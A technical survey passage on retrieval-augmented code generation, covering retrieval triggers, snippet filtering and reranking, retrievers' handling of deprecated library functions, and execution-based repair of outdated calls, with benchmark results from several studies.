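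### How Repoformer learned to decide

Wu and colleagues, also at Amazon, trained a model to decide whether to retrieve before any search is run. They had found that retrieval often made no difference. When StarCoder completed 455 functions from RepoEval, retrieved code turned 53 failures into passes and 16 passes into failures, and left the other 386 results unchanged.

To create the training examples, they removed pieces of code from about 18,000 public Python projects. A small model, StarCoderBase-1B, then filled each gap twice, once with ten retrieved snippets and once without. Wu and colleagues compared both attempts with the original code using edit similarity, which is higher when it takes fewer character changes to turn one text into the other. The label was "retrieve" if

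ES(attempt with snippets) − ES(attempt without) > 0

and "don't retrieve" otherwise. Fewer than 30% of the examples got the first label.

They trained the Repoformer models on 360,000 of these examples, less a portion held back for validation, both to decide whether to retrieve and to complete the code. In use, Repoformer reads the code before and after the gap and computes the probability of a special marker that requests retrieval. If the probability is above a threshold, usually 0.2, the system searches the project and adds the results to the prompt. This threshold applies to the expected benefit of retrieval, not to similarity.

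The smallest Repoformer, with a billion parameters, got these results when filling in calls to a project's own functions:

| When it retrieved | Tasks with retrieval | Edit similarity | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 100% | 72.02 | |
| When the marker's probability was above 0.2 | 61% | 72.72 | 28% |
| When the marker was the likeliest next token | 18% | 71.04 | 69% |

StarCoderBase-1B, the model Repoformer was trained from, scored 69.17 when it always retrieved. Repoformer scored 3.55 points higher, with 2.85 points coming from the extra training and only 0.70 from skipping retrieval. On another benchmark, skipping retrieval added only 0.02 points, so its main benefit was speed.

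Repoformer was also used to decide when larger models should retrieve. Using the one-billion-parameter version this way with StarCoderBase-16B cut response time by 24% and slightly raised accuracy.

Wu and colleagues compared this with triggers based on uncertainty, including the probability of the least likely token in a draft. These triggers worked fairly well for single lines but poorly for whole functions. A long function contains many arbitrary choices, such as variable names, so one unlikely token is weak evidence that the model needs help. Jain and colleagues used a similar measure in CloudAPIBench, but applied it only to a function's name.

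Repoformer decides whether to retrieve before any code is retrieved, so its decision can't depend on whether that code is outdated. At most, it can learn that retrieval tends to be unhelpful for certain kinds of gap in the code.

### From one decision to many

Later systems make finer decisions. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Impact-driven Context Filtering For Cross-file Code Completion*, measured how much each retrieved snippet changed the probability that a model gave to the correct code. On one part of RepoEval, 15% of the snippets helped, 5.6% did harm, and the rest made little difference. The harmful snippets affected about a fifth of the tasks.

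Removing only the harmful snippets raised the share of exactly correct completions from 47.27% to 49.96%. Identifying those snippets required knowing the right answer, so the researchers then trained models to predict each snippet's effect without it. Their system, CodeFilter, reads the snippets one by one, keeps those it predicts will help, and stops when it has enough. On average, it raised exact matches by 3% over ordinary retrieval and cut the retrieved text by more than 80%. Like Repoformer, it can also skip retrieval entirely.

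Methods that judge snippets one at a time, including similarity thresholds, can miss how snippets affect each other. *RepoShapley* (2026) points out that a snippet may help only when another one accompanies it, and that two relevant-looking snippets may contain conflicting code.

In *Beyond "What to Retrieve"*, Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026) present OpenCoder, a system that estimates the uncertainty about whether each retrieved item is relevant, complete and compatible with the task. It lowers the item's score according to this uncertainty and keeps the top 70% from each source. This relative cut-off removes the need to choose the threshold t, but it keeps most of the items even when all of them are bad. With GPT-4o-mini, OpenCoder solved 25 of 32 tasks, compared with 18 for ordinary retrieval. However, ordinary retrieval with the same testing and repair steps as OpenCoder also solved 25, so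 the gain can't be credited to the uncertainty scores. On ten further tasks with incomplete project code, this simpler system did substantially better than OpenCoder.

The model can also search for itself. In *Better Call Grep* (2026), it writes commands that search a project for exact text, such as a class or method name. This needs no similarity threshold, but a search for "lstsq" would return both old and new calls. Coding agents also decide for themselves when to look something up, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did so in the tests by Cipollone and colleagues.

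According to *How Does Chunking Affect Retrieval-Augmented Code Completion?* (2026), the most widely adopted approach to code completion with retrieval is still simpler than these methods: splitting files into pieces and retrieving the best matches. Much of the research still uses small models. For example, *Adaptive Critical Token-Aware Retrieval for Repository-Level Code Generation*, published in September 2026, includes tests on DeepSeek-Coder models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters.

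A system can also decline to write code when the retrieved documents aren't sufficient. *Assessing the Answerability of Queries in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2024) tested this with a second model that judged whether each request was answerable. The system answers fewer requests when the threshold for that judgement is stricter.

### Failures with the right documents

All of these rules try to keep bad documents out of the prompt, but good ones can cause failures too. Zhao, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Design Decisions of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, tested three models on three sets of Python tasks that use libraries such as Pandas and NumPy. For each task, they identified the functions in the reference solution and gave the model the documentation for exactly those functions. They then counted the tasks that a model solved without documentation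 but failed with it:

| Model | CoNaLa | DS1000 | Pandas and NumPy tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 6.0% | 7.0% | 12.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.1% | 8.9% | 7.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.0% | 5.1% | 3.0% |

The highest figure, 12.6%, came from the weakest model on one set of tasks, and the average was about 7%. On three question-answering tests, the figures ranged from 2.4% to 6.9%.

In one failure, the task was to find the date seven days ago. The model received the documentation for now() and timedelta() and called both functions correctly, but it didn't import the module that contains them. Without the documentation, it wrote the import and solved the task. The documents were relevant and accurate, but they led the model to use bare function names.

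Some of these failures probably have little to do with documentation, since almost any change to a prompt makes a model fail a few tasks it had solved before. The study did not control for this, for example by adding neutral text of the same length.

Zhao and colleagues also replaced some of the right documents with similar but unhelpful ones. Depending on the model and the tasks, the retriever had to find between 60% and 100% of the right documents before retrieval beat no retrieval. On the Pandas and NumPy tasks, CodeLlama-13B did worse with retrieval than without it, even when it received all the right documents. The libraries were well known, so the models had little to gain from documentation.

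Even a threshold that kept every right document and nothing else would not have prevented the failures in the table. A trigger could have prevented some of them by skipping retrieval on tasks the model could already solve. Testing a threshold therefore requires checking whether code generated with and without the retrieved documents works, because checking only the documents' relevance would miss these failures.

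## Reranking and filtering the retrieved candidates

A similarity threshold depends on the accuracy of the retriever's scores. A reranker is a second, slower model that replaces those scores. It scores each candidate together with the request and reorders the candidates, and the system keeps the top few. Some newer filters ignore similarity and predict whether a snippet will make the generated code better or worse.

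### Reading the request and the candidate together

An embedding model usually processes each stored item before any request arrives, so the same vector has to represent the item for every request. A cross-encoder, a common type of reranker, instead joins the request and one candidate into a single text and scores it. Each word of the request can then affect how the model processes each word of the candidate.

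A programmer who wants to solve AX = B for a matrix A with five rows and three columns might retrieve the page for torch.linalg.solve, which requires A to be square. Separate vectors for the query and the page would mostly reflect their shared subject, systems of linear equations. A cross-encoder processes the two texts together, so it can learn to give such a mismatched pair a low score. Unlike BM25, it also takes word order into account, so it can in principle distinguish (A, B) from (B, A).

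Reranking with a cross-encoder takes a lot of compute because the model has to run once for every pair of request and candidate, while a system can compute the candidates' embeddings once and store them. So systems rerank only a shortlist. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), BM25 finds 100 candidates and a cross-encoder picks the best ten. Reranking can't recover an up-to-date page that the first search left off the shortlist.

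What a reranker learns depends on the labels in its training data. *SPENCER* (2025), a code search system, trains its cross-encoder on pairs of requests and snippets that either match or don't. The standard loss for this, which training tries to make small, is

loss = −[y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)]

where y is 1 for a matching pair and 0 otherwise, and ŷ is the model's estimate of the chance of a match. Code that calls torch.lstsq matches a request for a least-squares fit, so y is 1 and training pushes its score up. The label doesn't depend on which version of PyTorch the programmer has.

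Partial matches are easier to train against. If the unmatched pairs in the training data include near misses, such as ends_with for a request that needs starts_with, the reranker can learn to distinguish them from correct matches. *SynH-Rank* (2026) attributes part of an existing reranker's success at code search to carefully chosen wrong examples. But a reranker can't learn whether an example fits the task from labels that only mark it as on the right subject.

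Weng and colleagues recommend storing information about when a snippet was valid separately from its relevance score. They suggest, for example, attaching a header to each retrieved snippet with its commit or the date of the index. A reranker would need training or instructions to use that header. Researchers have begun to work on related problems. *SynH-Rank* trains rerankers to consider code quality, and *FRESCO* (2026) tests rerankers on conflicting evidence that changes over time.

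### Why reranking leaves more distracting passages at the top

In their question-answering experiments, Amiraz and colleagues used a cross-encoder to rerank the top 20 Wikipedia passages for each question. The irrelevant passages in the top five positions had a higher average distracting effect after reranking than before.

If an irrelevant passage is still near the top after reranking, both the retriever and the cross-encoder have scored it as relevant. Because of this selection effect, better ranking leaves more convincing mistakes. In a code search for least squares, a reranker should easily remove a function that resizes images, but the old page for torch.lstsq would probably remain.

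The finding doesn't show that reranking lowers accuracy overall, because the averages leave out the relevant passages. Reranking may also bring the right passage into the prompt more often. On Natural Questions, one of the test sets, Llama-3.1-8B answered 56.7% of questions correctly when the right passage was among the five in the prompt and 12.8% when it wasn't. At those rates, accuracy would rise by about nine points if reranking supplied the right passage for an extra 20% of questions. One highly distracting passage lowered the models' accuracy by a similar amount, 6 to 11 points, when they also had the right passage. The nine-point estimate is rough because questions for which retrieval fails may be harder anyway.

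### Training the generator on hard distractors

Another option is to train the answering model to resist distractors that still reach the prompt. Amiraz and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama models on 800 questions, each with five passages, and compared three ways of choosing the passages. Two used the top five results, with or without reranking. The third, the hard set, used the most distracting passages they could find or generate. Half of its examples combined four of these with a relevant passage, and the other half contained only distractors.

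These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B after training on reranked passages or on the hard set:

| Test | Right passage missing, reranked set | Right passage missing, hard set | Right passage present, reranked set | Right passage present, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 19.9% | 32.0% | 63.2% | 59.8% |
| PopQA | 18.0% | 21.6% | 75.1% | 71.2% |
| TriviaQA | 58.4% | 68.9% | 87.5% | 87.0% |
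| WebQuestions | 30.4% | 36.8% | 59.6% | 59.7% |

Training on hard distractors helped most when the right passage was missing, but lowered accuracy by up to 3.9 points when it was present. Overall accuracy was higher on three of the four tests and slightly lower on PopQA. For the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, overall accuracy was higher on all four tests, by 2.1 to 7.6 points over the better of the other two training sets. Its accuracy with the right passage present fell only on Natural Questions.

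The difficulty of the distractors may not explain the whole gain. Half of the hard set had no relevant passage, probably a larger share than in the other two sets, so the model was also trained more on answering without one.

When no passage contains the answer, a correct answer has to come from what the model learned in training. The models apparently learned to disregard unhelpful passages and rely on that knowledge. For code, this should help with partial matches when the model knows the right function. It would help little with a function that changed after training, because the model would replace an old call from the prompt with an old call from memory. The model also might not recognise an outdated example as a distractor, because the old definition was correct for an earlier version, whereas the distractors used by Amiraz and colleagues never contained the right answer.

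### Do retrievers prefer current code?

Geng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *CoQuIR*, tested whether 23 retrievers rank good code above bad code. One part of this benchmark covers deprecated functions. It builds on the 145 pairs of deprecated functions and replacements from *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* and contains 26,321 requests, each with a current and a deprecated version of the same code. In one example, the two versions differ only in how they convert a TensorFlow value to a floating-point number:

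```python
# Current
x = tf.cast(x, tf.float32)

# Deprecated
x = tf.to_float(x)
```

GPT-4o mini wrote the requests by summarising the code in one to three sentences. It was instructed not to name either function, so a retriever couldn't succeed just by matching the function's name.

Geng and colleagues used two measures of preference. Pairwise preference accuracy is the share of pairs in which the current code gets the higher score. The margin-based ranking score also depends on where the two versions appear in the results. For one pair it is

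1 / rank of current code − 1 / rank of deprecated code

If the current code comes first and the deprecated code second, the score is 1 − 1/2, or 50%. If they come 40th and 41st, the score is close to zero, since neither would reach the prompt. A retriever with no preference would average about 50% on the first measure and 0% on the second. These are some of the results:

| Retriever | Pairwise preference accuracy | Margin-based ranking score |
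|---|---|---|
| Voyage-code-3 | 57.3% | 8.0% |
| RepLLaMA-3B | 55.4% | 3.8% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 53.4% | 2.7% |
| GTE-base | 50.6% | 1.1% |
| E5-large | 46.8% | 1.5% |
| BM25 | 17.7% | −2.0% |

Even the best retriever, Voyage-code-3, ranked the current version above the deprecated one only 57.3% of the time. BM25's 17.7% is more likely due to ties than to a strong preference for deprecated code. The measure counts a tie as a failure, and two snippets would often get the same BM25 score if they differ only in a call that doesn't appear in the request. BM25's margin-based score is close to zero, which is consistent with frequent ties.

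Some of the retrievers accept an instruction along with the request, so Geng and colleagues tried "Please retrieve updated code" and "Please retrieve outdated code". Across the benchmark, the retrievers' preferences were nearly the same whether the instruction asked for good code, asked for bad code or was left out.

The requests in *CoQuIR* didn't specify a library version, so the benchmark measures a general preference for newer functions. That preference would be wrong for a project pinned to an old version. *CoQuIR* also tested only retrievers, and a cross-encoder might do better on the same pairs.

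### Training a retriever to avoid deprecated functions

Geng and colleagues retrained the 3- and 8-billion-parameter versions of RepLLaMA on pairs of good and bad code. For the deprecated functions, they had language models write pairs of short programs, one using the old function and the other using its replacement. Training raised the preference measures across the benchmark by up to 20–30% and had little effect on how well the retriever found relevant code.

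However, the training data covered the same 145 function pairs as the test. The test programs were new, but the retriever could have learned to avoid tf.to_float specifically without learning anything about deprecation in general. The result therefore doesn't show how well it would handle functions deprecated after training. A maintainer could add new pairs and retrain the retriever, but could also use the same list of pairs to label the stored examples for a version filter.

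In a test with three small code models, combining the retrained retriever with demonstrations of good code also led the models to generate more current calls and fewer deprecated ones. This is more direct evidence than the ranking scores, but the retriever had again trained on the functions in the test.

### Rewarding a retriever for useful code

In *RLCoder*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a language model's predictions as the training signal, so no one had to label which candidates were relevant. They removed a piece of code from a real project, retrieved candidates from the project's other files, and measured how well a small model, DeepSeekCoder-1B, predicted the missing code with each candidate in the prompt.

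The measure was perplexity, which is lower when the model finds the missing code more likely:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(yᵢ))

Here N is the number of tokens in the missing code, and P(yᵢ) is the probability of token i given the prompt and the tokens before it. The candidate with the lowest perplexity gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0. RLCoder gives extra weight to the first few tokens and to function names, because a wrong name often spoils the whole completion.

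RLCoder also puts an empty candidate in the store. The system drops any snippet that the retriever ranks below the empty one, so the retriever learns its own cut-off. Wang and colleagues show why this is useful with a case where retrieved code led the model to use a nonexistent attribute, \_\_values. Without the retrieved code, the model completed the line correctly.

DeepSeekCoder-7B produced exactly the right completion for 30.28% of the Python tasks in CrossCodeEval, a benchmark of code that depends on other files, when it used RLCoder's retriever. It scored 23.30% with the embedding model RLCoder started from, 18.31% with BM25 and 9.46% with no retrieval. On a separate set of completions at random places in projects, removing the empty candidate reduced exact matches by a relative 7.69% on average.

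### Positive, neutral and negative snippets

Li and colleagues, who built CodeFilter, used a similar signal to label each snippet separately. Let L be the log-likelihood of the correct code, the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The score of a snippet is the relative change in L when the snippet joins the prompt:

S = (L with the snippet − L without it) / |L without it|

A snippet is positive if S is above 10%, negative if S is below −5%, and neutral otherwise. Suppose L is −20 without any snippet. One that raises it to −17 scores 15% and is positive, while one that lowers it to −21.5 scores −7.5% and is negative. (The paper prints the denominator without the absolute value, which would reverse the labels, because log-likelihoods are negative.)

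Only about half of RepoEval's function-call tasks had any positive snippet among the ten retrieved, and most of those had just one or two. Keeping only the positive snippets raised StarCoderBase-3B's exact-match rate from 47.27% to 49.47%. Removing only the neutral ones left the rate almost unchanged at 47.02%, so the harm here came from particular snippets rather than the length of the prompt.

CodeFilter, which learned these labels from about 400,000 snippets, helped most on tasks with at least one negative snippet. On those tasks, StarCoderBase-7B got 10.63% of function calls exactly right with all ten retrieved snippets, 11.02% with none, and 22.83% after CodeFilter training.

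Some of that gain comes from training the model to complete code as well as to filter. Li and colleagues separated the two effects by giving the filtered prompts to other models. CodeLlama-7B scored 47.59% with all ten snippets, 49.22% with only the snippets that a smaller CodeFilter model kept, and 51.53% when it was itself trained as a CodeFilter model. By this comparison, filtering accounts for a little under half of the gain. For DeepSeek-R1, the strongest model they tried, the filter raised exact matches only from 54.88% to 55.03%.

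### Judging snippets as a set

*RepoShapley* evaluates snippets as a set, because they can depend on each other or conflict, as deprecated and updated versions of a function do. It uses the Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing a team's result among its members. A snippet's Shapley value is the average change in the log-likelihood of the correct code when the snippet is added to each possible set of the other snippets.

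Ten snippets form 1,024 possible sets, too many to run through the model for every training example. The researchers therefore measured each snippet's effect alone, Δᵢ, and estimated the value of a set S with

v(S) = σ(β Σ Δᵢ) − σ(0)

where the sum is over the snippets in S, σ is an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends, and β sets how quickly it flattens. The curve gives less credit to a fifth helpful snippet than to the first. But the formula still depends only on the sum of the separate effects, so it can't represent two snippets that help alone and conflict together. It also ranks the snippets in the same order as their separate effects.

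Any information about conflicts must come from the next step. The model generates code with each of about 18 promising sets of snippets, and the researchers keep the set whose output is closest to the correct code. When the sets included only the top-ranked snippets, up to various cut-offs, the trained system got 45.15% of lines exactly right. Adding pairs and triples from the three best snippets raised this to 61.34%.

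The final system learns to predict which snippets belong to the best set. With StarCoderBase-7B, it got 58.79% of RepoEval's function calls exactly right, compared with 53.62% for CodeFilter and 50.38% when all ten snippets were used. On whole functions, it had a pass rate of 41.84%, compared with 37.79% for CodeFilter. For function calls, 24% of the snippets it kept had low similarity scores that a threshold might have filtered out.

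The filter also helped stronger models that had no part in its training. On function calls, exact matches rose from 55.94% to 60.19% for GPT-5 and from 57.56% to 61.74% for Claude Opus 4.1. But on about 8% of RepoEval tasks, the system did worse with the filter than with all ten snippets. If every retrieved snippet is poor, the filter may keep some instead of dropping them all.

### Would these training signals catch an outdated snippet?

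RLCoder, CodeFilter and RepoShapley all reward snippets that make a project's own code more likely, and that code may be old. If the missing line calls torch.lstsq, this measure counts an example that calls torch.lstsq as useful and may count one that calls torch.linalg.lstsq as harmful. A filter trained this way could learn to match the surrounding code, which is right for a project that still runs on PyTorch 1.8 but wrong for one that is moving to version 2.6.

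Even when the correct code is current, an outdated snippet can earn a positive label. Suppose the missing line is

```python
X = torch.linalg.lstsq(A, B).solution
```

and its log-likelihood is −12 without retrieval. An old example makes "lstsq" and "solution" more likely, which might add 6, and makes "linalg" and the order of A and B less likely, which might subtract 3. The total rises to −9, and the snippet scores 25%. These numbers are invented, but old and new calls usually share most of their text, so the parts that stayed the same can outweigh the part that changed.

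RLCoder rewards only the best candidate, so it should rank a current example above an old one if both are on the list, and its extra weight on function names would help when the name has changed. CodeFilter labels each snippet separately and could mark both the current and the old example as positive. RepoShapley compares the generated code with the correct code, so it should favour a set of snippets that leads to the current call.

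If the old snippet is the only one that covers the function, all three might reward it. In the signature experiment by Weng and colleagues, the old \_nullpager call, with its extra argument, fails on the current version, yet it is 69% similar to the correct call by *RepoShapley*'s measure. An invented call would probably score lower, so the old definition would get the label "keep".

None of the three studies tested its filter on outdated code. Researchers could do so by building training examples from a library's history, as Weng and colleagues did for their tests. In each example, the missing code would come from after a signature change, the candidates would include the old definition, and the prompt would include the target version. Running the generated code, instead of measuring its similarity to the original, would show whether a small textual difference breaks the program.

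## Checking and repairing the generated code

If an outdated example gets past the version filter, the similarity threshold and the reranker, a system can still catch the error it causes. It can check each call in the generated code against the installed version of the library, run the code, and send any error message back to the model for another attempt.

Comparing the code's calls with the installed library takes the least work of any check, since it needs no test inputs. A program turns the code into a syntax tree, a structured representation of its imports, calls and arguments, and looks up each function in the library. Searching the text for old names is simpler but less accurate. *APILOT* (Bai, Xuan and colleagues, 2024) describes a text-matching tool that reported a security problem in code that only printed the warning "hashlib.md5() is insecure". A syntax tree records that name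 as part of a string, so a program that checks only calls would ignore it.

This check can miss removed functions such as torch.lstsq, whose stub in PyTorch 2.6 makes the old call look valid until someone runs it.

The system in *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* treats the model's first program as a draft. It tests whether the program compiles and runs, and then a separate validator compares the program with the official API and the task.

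### One repair, step by step

Suppose a project uses PyTorch 2.6, the retriever returned the page for version 1.8, and the model copied the old call:

```python
X = torch.lstsq(B, A).solution[:A.size(1)]
```

1. **Run the code.** The system tries the call on two small matrices. The stub raises an error, and its message, which is in PyTorch 2.6's source code, includes the line that should replace the old call.
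2. **Search again.** The system adds the new name to its query. The word "linalg" now counts towards the score, which favours the current page over the 1.8 page.
3. **Rewrite the call.** PyTorch's current page shows that a caller can leave out the driver, because PyTorch then picks one that suits the hardware. The model writes `X = torch.linalg.lstsq(A, B).solution`.
4. **Test the result.** The half-updated call, torch.linalg.lstsq(B, A), can also run without an error, so the system has to check the answer too.

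The definition of least squares supplies a test that doesn't depend on any documentation page. At the solution,

Aᵀ(AX − B) = 0

In the worked example on the old page, the first column of AX − B is (14, −1, −1, −1, −1), and multiplying it by Aᵀ gives three zeros. If the model had swapped A and B, X would usually have the wrong shape to compute AX. If A and B had the same number of columns, the calculation would run but would almost never give zeros.

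This repair is easy because PyTorch's developers wrote an error message that names the replacement. For torch.gels, which they removed completely, Python raises only an error that torch has no attribute of that name. The system would then have to search for the replacement using a description of the task.

### Asking the model to check its own code

A model can also look for errors without running anything. For *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik and colleagues added two instructions to prompts that already contained the function's documentation. One told the model to analyse the documentation before writing code, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. The other, called self-reflection, told it to check its finished code. For a deprecated function, the model had to verify that:

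- the deprecated function did not appear in the code
- the code used the replacement correctly, with all its required arguments
- there were no unsupported or invented arguments
- the code was valid Python and could run

If any check failed, the model had to rewrite the code and check it again.

These are the average executable rates, the share of programs using the update that ran without an error:

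| Kind of change | Documentation only | With chain-of-thought | With chain-of-thought and self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deprecated or removed function | 77.2% | 79.2% | 78.9% |
| Modified function | 58.2% | 60.2% | 67.9% |
| New function | 63.7% | 64.3% | 74.8% |
| Average | 66.4% | 67.9% | 73.9% |

Ashik and colleagues report the overall gain as a relative increase of 11.33%. The absolute gain is 7.5 percentage points, with about 1.5 from chain-of-thought and 6 from self-reflection. They didn't test self-reflection without chain-of-thought.

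With documentation alone, 92.9% of programs adopted the update. Chain-of-thought added only about 1.5 points, and self-reflection added less than one.

Five results make up nearly two thirds of the average rise in executable rate. CodeLlama-13B's rate on modified functions, which had fallen to 14% with documentation, recovered to 64%, and the four DeepSeek-R1 models gained between 17 and 31 points on new functions. GPT-4o mini, the strongest model, gained 7 points on modified functions, 11 on new ones and none on deprecated ones.

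When a model checks its own code, it may also repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error. GPT-4o mini did not catch its misspelling of 'genz-malik' in the self-check, but running the program revealed it at once.

### Telling the model which functions to avoid

APILOT uses a program to check the generated code. To find outdated functions, Bai and colleagues compared the syntax trees of Python packages before and after each commit, looking for functions that developers had removed, marked as deprecated, or given different arguments or return values. They also included functions with known security flaws in older versions.

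When the generated code calls one of these functions, APILOT adds the function's name to a ban list in the prompt and has the model try again, up to three times. If outdated calls remain, APILOT gives the user the code with a warning.

Bai and colleagues tested this on 723 functions and seven models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. Each prompt described a task that one of the outdated functions performs. The table shows how often the models used that function, and how often they used any outdated function:

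| Kind of function | That function, without APILOT | That function, with APILOT | Any outdated function, without APILOT | Any outdated function, with APILOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deprecated | 28.8% | 4.2% | 91.3% | 21.5% |
| Flawed in older versions | 25.4% | 2.1% | 48.2% | 2.7% |
| Changed or removed | 53.4% | 5.7% | 89.9% | 18.7% |

Elsewhere, Bai and colleagues give 5.7% instead of 4.2% for deprecated functions. On average, use of the function in question fell by 89.42%. The smaller improvement in the last two columns shows that models sometimes replaced one outdated function with another. For example, a model that had to avoid tf.raw_ops.Switch used tf.constant, which was also on the list.

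A ban list blocks outdated functions but doesn't supply their replacements. Bai and colleagues attribute some of the remaining outdated calls to models whose training data was too old to include an alternative. Retrieving the replacement's documentation might have helped these models.

The share of programs that ran rose by 27.54%, but a score from GPT-3.5 for how well the code did its task fell by 6.84%. Generation took about twice as long. The longer prompts also led some models to write trivial or empty code, which Mixtral did in 22.3% of cases.

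### Searching again after a failed run

Su, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *EVOR*, used the results of each run to improve both the next search and the store. Their loop works like this:

1. The retriever searches the store with the original question, and the model writes a draft program.
2. The system runs the draft on sample inputs, which a model also wrote.
3. Using the question, the draft and any error messages, a model writes a new query for the information that is still missing.
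4. The system adds the draft to the store, together with its error message if it failed.
5. The retriever searches again with the new query.

The loop ends when three runs in a row give the same result, or after 30 rounds.

To make sure the models hadn't already learned the answers, Su and colleagues modified two Python libraries, SciPy (142 problems) and TensorFlow (45), and used two programming languages with little public code, Ring (107) and Pony (113). The store began with documentation, working code snippets and examples of errors.

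These are the pass rates for ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo):

| Method | SciPy | TensorFlow | Ring | Pony | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 17.6% | 11.1% | 3.7% | 1.8% | 8.6% |
| One search, no updates | 32.6% | 40.0% | 11.7% | 5.2% | 22.4% |
| New queries only | 32.9% | 44.4% | 27.8% | 8.5% | 28.4% |
| New stored code only | 33.5% | 42.2% | 13.5% | 6.1% | 23.8% |
| Both | 37.9% | 53.3% | 36.6% | 13.5% | 35.3% |

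Updating both the queries and the stored code added 12.9 points to the average, compared with 6.0 and 1.4 points from updating only one. This is probably because the new queries could find the newly stored code. CodeLlama showed a similar pattern, rising from 20.4% to 32.2% with both updates. ChatGPT's largest gain, however, came from Ring. On the changed libraries, which are closer to the problem of outdated examples, updating both added 5 points for SciPy and 13 for TensorFlow (six of its 45 problems).

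Storing every program that runs is risky because a program can run and still give the wrong answer or use a deprecated call. Xiong and colleagues saw an agent's accuracy fall when it stored its outputs without checking whether they were correct.

### Compiler errors in Lean

Lean gives more reliable feedback, since its compiler accepts a finished proof only if every step is valid. *LeanSearch v2* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used this to test how much retrieval quality matters in a repair loop. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted a proof. If the proof failed to compile, the system retrieved theorems, and the model tried again with those theorems and the error messages, for up to eight rounds.

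Gao and colleagues kept this loop fixed and changed only the retriever. They compared three existing retrievers (LeanStateSearch, LeanFinder and INF-X-Retriever) with two modes of their own retriever. The standard mode searches for individual theorems. In the reasoning mode, a model sketches a proof, searches for a theorem to support each step, and revises the sketch if the library lacks one.

| Retriever | 100 graduate-level algebra problems | 50 theorems from Mathlib |
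|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 4% |
| LeanStateSearch | 7% | 6% |
| LeanFinder | 12% | 10% |
| LeanSearch v2, standard mode | 14% | 10% |
| INF-X-Retriever | 16% | 10% |
| LeanSearch v2, reasoning mode | 20% | 14% |

With compiler errors but no retrieval, the model proved only 4% of the theorems. It tended to prove more when retrieval was better. In a separate test, the reasoning mode found 46.1% of the groups of theorems needed for a proof, compared with 28.2% for INF-X-Retriever.

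The difference between 16% and 20% could be chance, and those two retrievers had the advantage of searching before the first attempt as well as after each failure. The standard mode searched only after a failure, so its 14% is better evidence that searching in response to errors can help. Gao and colleagues didn't count how many errors came from outdated theorem names.

### Errors that running the code doesn't reveal

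In most programming languages, wrong code can run without raising an error. The simplest case is a deprecated call. In PyTorch 1.9 to 1.12, `torch.lstsq` only produces a warning, so a loop that responds only to errors will accept it. In the packages that Bai and colleagues examined, the time from deprecation to removal ranged from 104 days for Pillow to 1,550 days for Tornado. One remedy is to run Python with `-W error`, which turns warnings into errors, but unrelated warnings will then stop the program too.

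A deprecated function may also give wrong answers that its replacement would avoid. In the forum thread *Torch.lstsq returns wrong results*, a user got a wrong answer from torch.lstsq for a matrix whose two rows were identical, while SciPy's least-squares function gave the right one. According to PyTorch's old documentation, torch.lstsq is meant only for full-rank matrices, and this matrix was not full-rank. The advice in the thread was to use torch.linalg.lstsq.

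Changed defaults are harder to notice because the call is still current. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026) gives an example of machine learning code that relies on the default value of a parameter called gamma. When the library's developers change that default, the trained model's accuracy changes, but the code raises no error and no test fails.

Even when a test fails, the error message may not help the next search. *Who Broke Me?* (2026) describes a chatbot plugin that used lodash, a JavaScript library, to pick three random coffee shops. In an older version of lodash, `_.sample` with a count of 3 returned three items. The newer `_.sample` takes no count, so JavaScript ignores the extra argument and the function returns one item. Six tests failed, but the errors mentioned only the test file. A retriever that searched with those errors would be unlikely to find the lodash documentation.

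Tests can also contain the same mistake as the code. *Update from Hell* (Luo, He et al., 2026) describes a project whose program and test both found files with `glob.sync`. A new version of the glob library required `globSync` instead, so both needed updating. If `glob.sync` had kept working but returned different files, the test would still have passed, because the program and the test would have found the same files.

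The same can happen when a model takes both its code and its tests from one outdated page. For example, a test might replace click's _nullpager with a stand-in copied from the old definition, and the stand-in would accept the old call.

### Testing where the old and new versions differ

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted but Wrong*, measured how often wrong code passes a test. They used 73 tasks in which a program had to keep working after an upgrade of Python, Node.js or SQLite. For each task, they assembled possible repairs from documented pieces of code and ran every repair.

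With only typical inputs, the tests accepted 41.0% of the wrong repairs. Adding one input, chosen from the release notes to exercise the change, reduced this to 6.5%. For example, PyTorch changed how torch.floor_divide rounds, and dividing −3 by 2 would reveal the change, while dividing 7 by 2 would not.

The expected results came from running the original program on the old version rather than from a model or documentation page. This works for upgrades, where the program should usually keep its old behaviour, but not for new code, which has no earlier version to compare with.

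Models can write useful test inputs too. GPT-5.6-luna was given the release notes and the visible requirements, but not the repairs, and wrote three inputs per task. These inputs reduced the share of accepted wrong repairs to 7.0%. When models wrote tests for their own repairs, they accepted fewer wrong ones, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant.

In another experiment, models wrote whole programs. Among the wrong programs that ran without errors, the extra input reduced the share that passed from 51.7% to 11.4% for gpt-oss-20b and from 65.3% to 11.3% for Qwen3.6. GPT-5.6-luna wrote few wrong programs, but they were much harder to catch, and the share that passed fell only from 71.3% to 48.1%.

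### Version errors in coding agents

Coding agents can inspect the installed library, run code and respond to errors, but they still often fail when a library changes. Luo and colleagues gave agents 203 real upgrades that had required changes to a project's own code. The agents had an hour for each task and could read documentation and run tests. The best combination of agent and model, GitHub's Copilot CLI with GPT-5.5, passed the hidden tests on 100 tasks, or 49.3%. Agents often updated some of the affected files but missed others. Instructions to consult migration guides, check the whole project and test the changes raised the pass rate, in relative terms, by 15.0% for Copilot CLI and 6.1% for Codex with the same model.

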